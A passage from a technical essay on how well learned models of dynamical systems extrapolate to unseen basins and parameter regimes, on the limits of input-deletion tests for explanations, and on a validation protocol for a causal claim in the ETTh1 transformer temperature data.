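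Göring and colleagues show that if a method such as SINDy chooses from a list of terms that includes all the true ones, one trajectory from one basin is enough to determine the behaviour in every basin. The exception is a trajectory that satisfies an extra algebraic equation, as a circular orbit does. For model classes that can represent any smooth rule, they prove that infinitely many models fit the training basin perfectly but fail elsewhere, and that more data from the same basin doesn't rule them out.

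Training can even move a network away from the true dynamics. Göring and colleagues took networks that reproduced both basins of the Duffing system and trained them further on data from only one. The error in the other basin rose about 20-fold, while the error in the training basin hardly changed.

Flexible models can sometimes succeed despite the theorem. In *Learning Beyond Experience*, Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) trained reservoir computers on ten trajectories from one basin of the Duffing system. When the starting positions and velocities ranged from −10 to 10, the model found the other resting point and correctly predicted most of its basin. A trajectory that starts far out can cross to the other side before it settles, so the training data probably contained information about the force on both sides. When the range was −4 to 4, the model predicted a resting point at about 1.1, but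 the true one is at 3.16.

Another test used a pendulum that comes to rest above one of three magnets. After training on trajectories that all ended at one magnet, the model predicted the correct magnet for about 67 per cent of new starting points, compared with 47 per cent for guessing the nearest magnet. But near one of the unseen resting points, it predicted a small endless cycle instead of coming to rest. The model had therefore learned roughly where trajectories end up but not exactly what happens there.

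*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that training for prediction can reach unseen regimes. It describes a transformer with only 8,304 parameters that learned the logistic map,

x(t+1) = r·x(t)·(1 − x(t))

The network was trained only to predict the next value from past values and the map's parameter r. The training values of r lay between 2 and 3, where the series settles to a constant. For larger r, the true map alternates between two values, then four, then eight, and eventually becomes chaotic. The network reproduced seven of these doublings, up to a cycle of 128 values. The spacing between them shrank by a factor of 4.6687, close to the theoretical limit of 4.6692. When the researchers shuffled the values of r among the training series, the doublings disappeared.

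The result is impressive, but the test was easier than one on a new basin. The series started at random points between 0 and 1, so even those that soon settled provided data on how the map acts across its whole range. The network had to extrapolate in r, which simply multiplies the rest of the formula. One-step error was again an incomplete guide to long-run accuracy. Late in training, it fell from 0.0011 to 0.0002 for unseen values of r, while the mismatch in long-run behaviour almost tripled.

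Extrapolating in a control parameter is harder when nobody has recorded it. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) studies models that share most of their parameters across recordings and learn a few numbers, called features, for each recording. The features often track the real control parameter. But if a single feature sets all of a model's parameters, changing it alters where the system rests and how fast it returns there together, although the two vary separately in many real systems.

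Trede and colleagues therefore used separate features for the two properties. They trained models on the Selkov oscillator only at settings where it comes to rest. The models with separate features correctly predicted that oscillations would begin at other settings and stop again at settings beyond those. Models given a second feature without divided roles did not predict this. For the Lorenz system, a penalty that limited how many parameters the feature affected helped the model predict the change to chaos. In both cases, structure that the designers imposed made the model more accurate in unseen regimes.

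Their assumptions also have limits. Suppose a quantity decays at rate p, so over a time step of 0.1 it is multiplied by e^(−0.1p). A step-by-step model whose multiplier must change linearly with p can match this for small p by using 1 − 0.1p:

| p | True multiplier | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.082 | −1.5 |

At p = 25, the model predicts a growing oscillation, although the real quantity almost vanishes in one step. Trede and colleagues derive an estimate of this error from the trained model. In this example, the estimate is half the square of 0.1p, so a tolerance of 0.02 would limit forecasts to values of p up to 2.

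No test of this kind covers every possible regime. Durstewitz and colleagues describe a network that predicted a simulated neuron's change from bursts of activity to regular spiking after training only on data from before the change. But they also call the problem intractable in its most general form. Passing the test in one new regime is some reason to trust a model there, but the model may still fail in another.

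### Removing inputs

Many explanation methods come with a deletion test, which removes an input and measures how much the forecast or its error changes. This can check whether an explanation is faithful to the model, but not whether it is faithful to the process being forecast, because removing an input changes only the data the model receives.

In the example with the hidden variable z, removing x raises the squared error for y from 0.45 to 1.25. The test correctly shows that the model depends heavily on x, yet x has no effect on y. Retraining the model after removing x gives the same result, because x contains information about z that no other input provides.

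Deleting an input can also make a real cause look unimportant. If two sensors record the same cause, a model retrained without one of them can use the other and forecast just as well.

Deleting an input without retraining the model may create inputs unlike any in the data. Suppose sensors A and B always agree, and a network has learned the forecast A + 5·(A − B). While the sensors agree, the forecast is perfect and B adds nothing to its accuracy. But if both read 20 and someone replaces B with zero, the forecast jumps from 20 to 120, which makes B appear very important.

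Deleting part of a network has the same limit. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* blocked the attention link through which r influenced the forecast in one trained network. The long-run mismatch rose from 0.03 to 0.61, which is good evidence that this network used the link. In networks trained from other random starts, r's influence could run mainly through a different layer. The test could also show a large effect in a network that had learned a false rule.

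### A protocol for a real recording

The electrical transformer readings in ETTh1 are a good example of real data without a known answer. The dataset contains about two years of hourly oil temperatures and six series of electrical load. Suppose a forecaster's coefficients imply that one extra unit of load raises the oil temperature by 0.3 °C after two hours. This is plausible because current heats a transformer. But the dataset doesn't include the weather, and a heatwave could raise both the oil temperature and, through demand for cooling, the load.

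Before running the tests in the table, the researcher writes down the claim and how far it may be off, for example a rise of 0.2 to 0.4 °C after one to three hours. She also sets aside one summer of data.

| Test | What the researcher does | What would count against the result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulates 20 recordings with the link and 20 where hidden weather drives both series | Her method reports the link almost as often when it is absent |
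| Added link | Adds two invented inputs to the real data, and makes only one of them affect the oil temperature | The method misses the real effect, gets its lag or size wrong, or reports the other input |
| Repeated fits | Refits from new random starts and on separate three-month blocks | The sign changes, or the lag or size leaves the stated range |
| Intervention | Finds times when operators moved load to another transformer for reasons unrelated to weather | The oil does not cool by about the predicted amount |
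| New conditions | Forecasts the withheld summer using models trained with and without load | Load does not improve the forecasts, or the summer data imply a different effect |
| Changed inputs | Raises the recent load values slightly and recomputes the forecast | The forecast hardly changes or moves the wrong way |

The simulations show how strongly a positive finding supports a real link. If the method reports the link in 18 of the 20 recordings that contain it and in 12 of the 20 that don't, finding it in the real data multiplies the odds that the link is real by only 1.5. If the method reports it in only one of the 20 recordings without it, the same finding multiplies the odds by 18.

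The failures have different consequences. If the method fails on the simulations or the added link, it can't settle the question with these data, but the effect may still exist. If the forecast doesn't respond to a change in load, the claim is wrong about the model, so the model provides no evidence for the claim. If the size of the effect changes between seasons, the link may be real but depend on something the model leaves out. If operators remove a large load and the oil doesn't cool, even though the cooling system and the weather stayed the same, the claim is probably false.

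ETTh1 has no record of such switches. Without one, even a result that passes every other test supports only the claim that load helps to predict oil temperature. The researcher could add local weather records and refit the model. If the effect of load then shrinks almost to zero, weather is the more likely explanation. If it stays near 0.3 °C, she has ruled out weather as a rival explanation and could next ask the operators for their switching logs.
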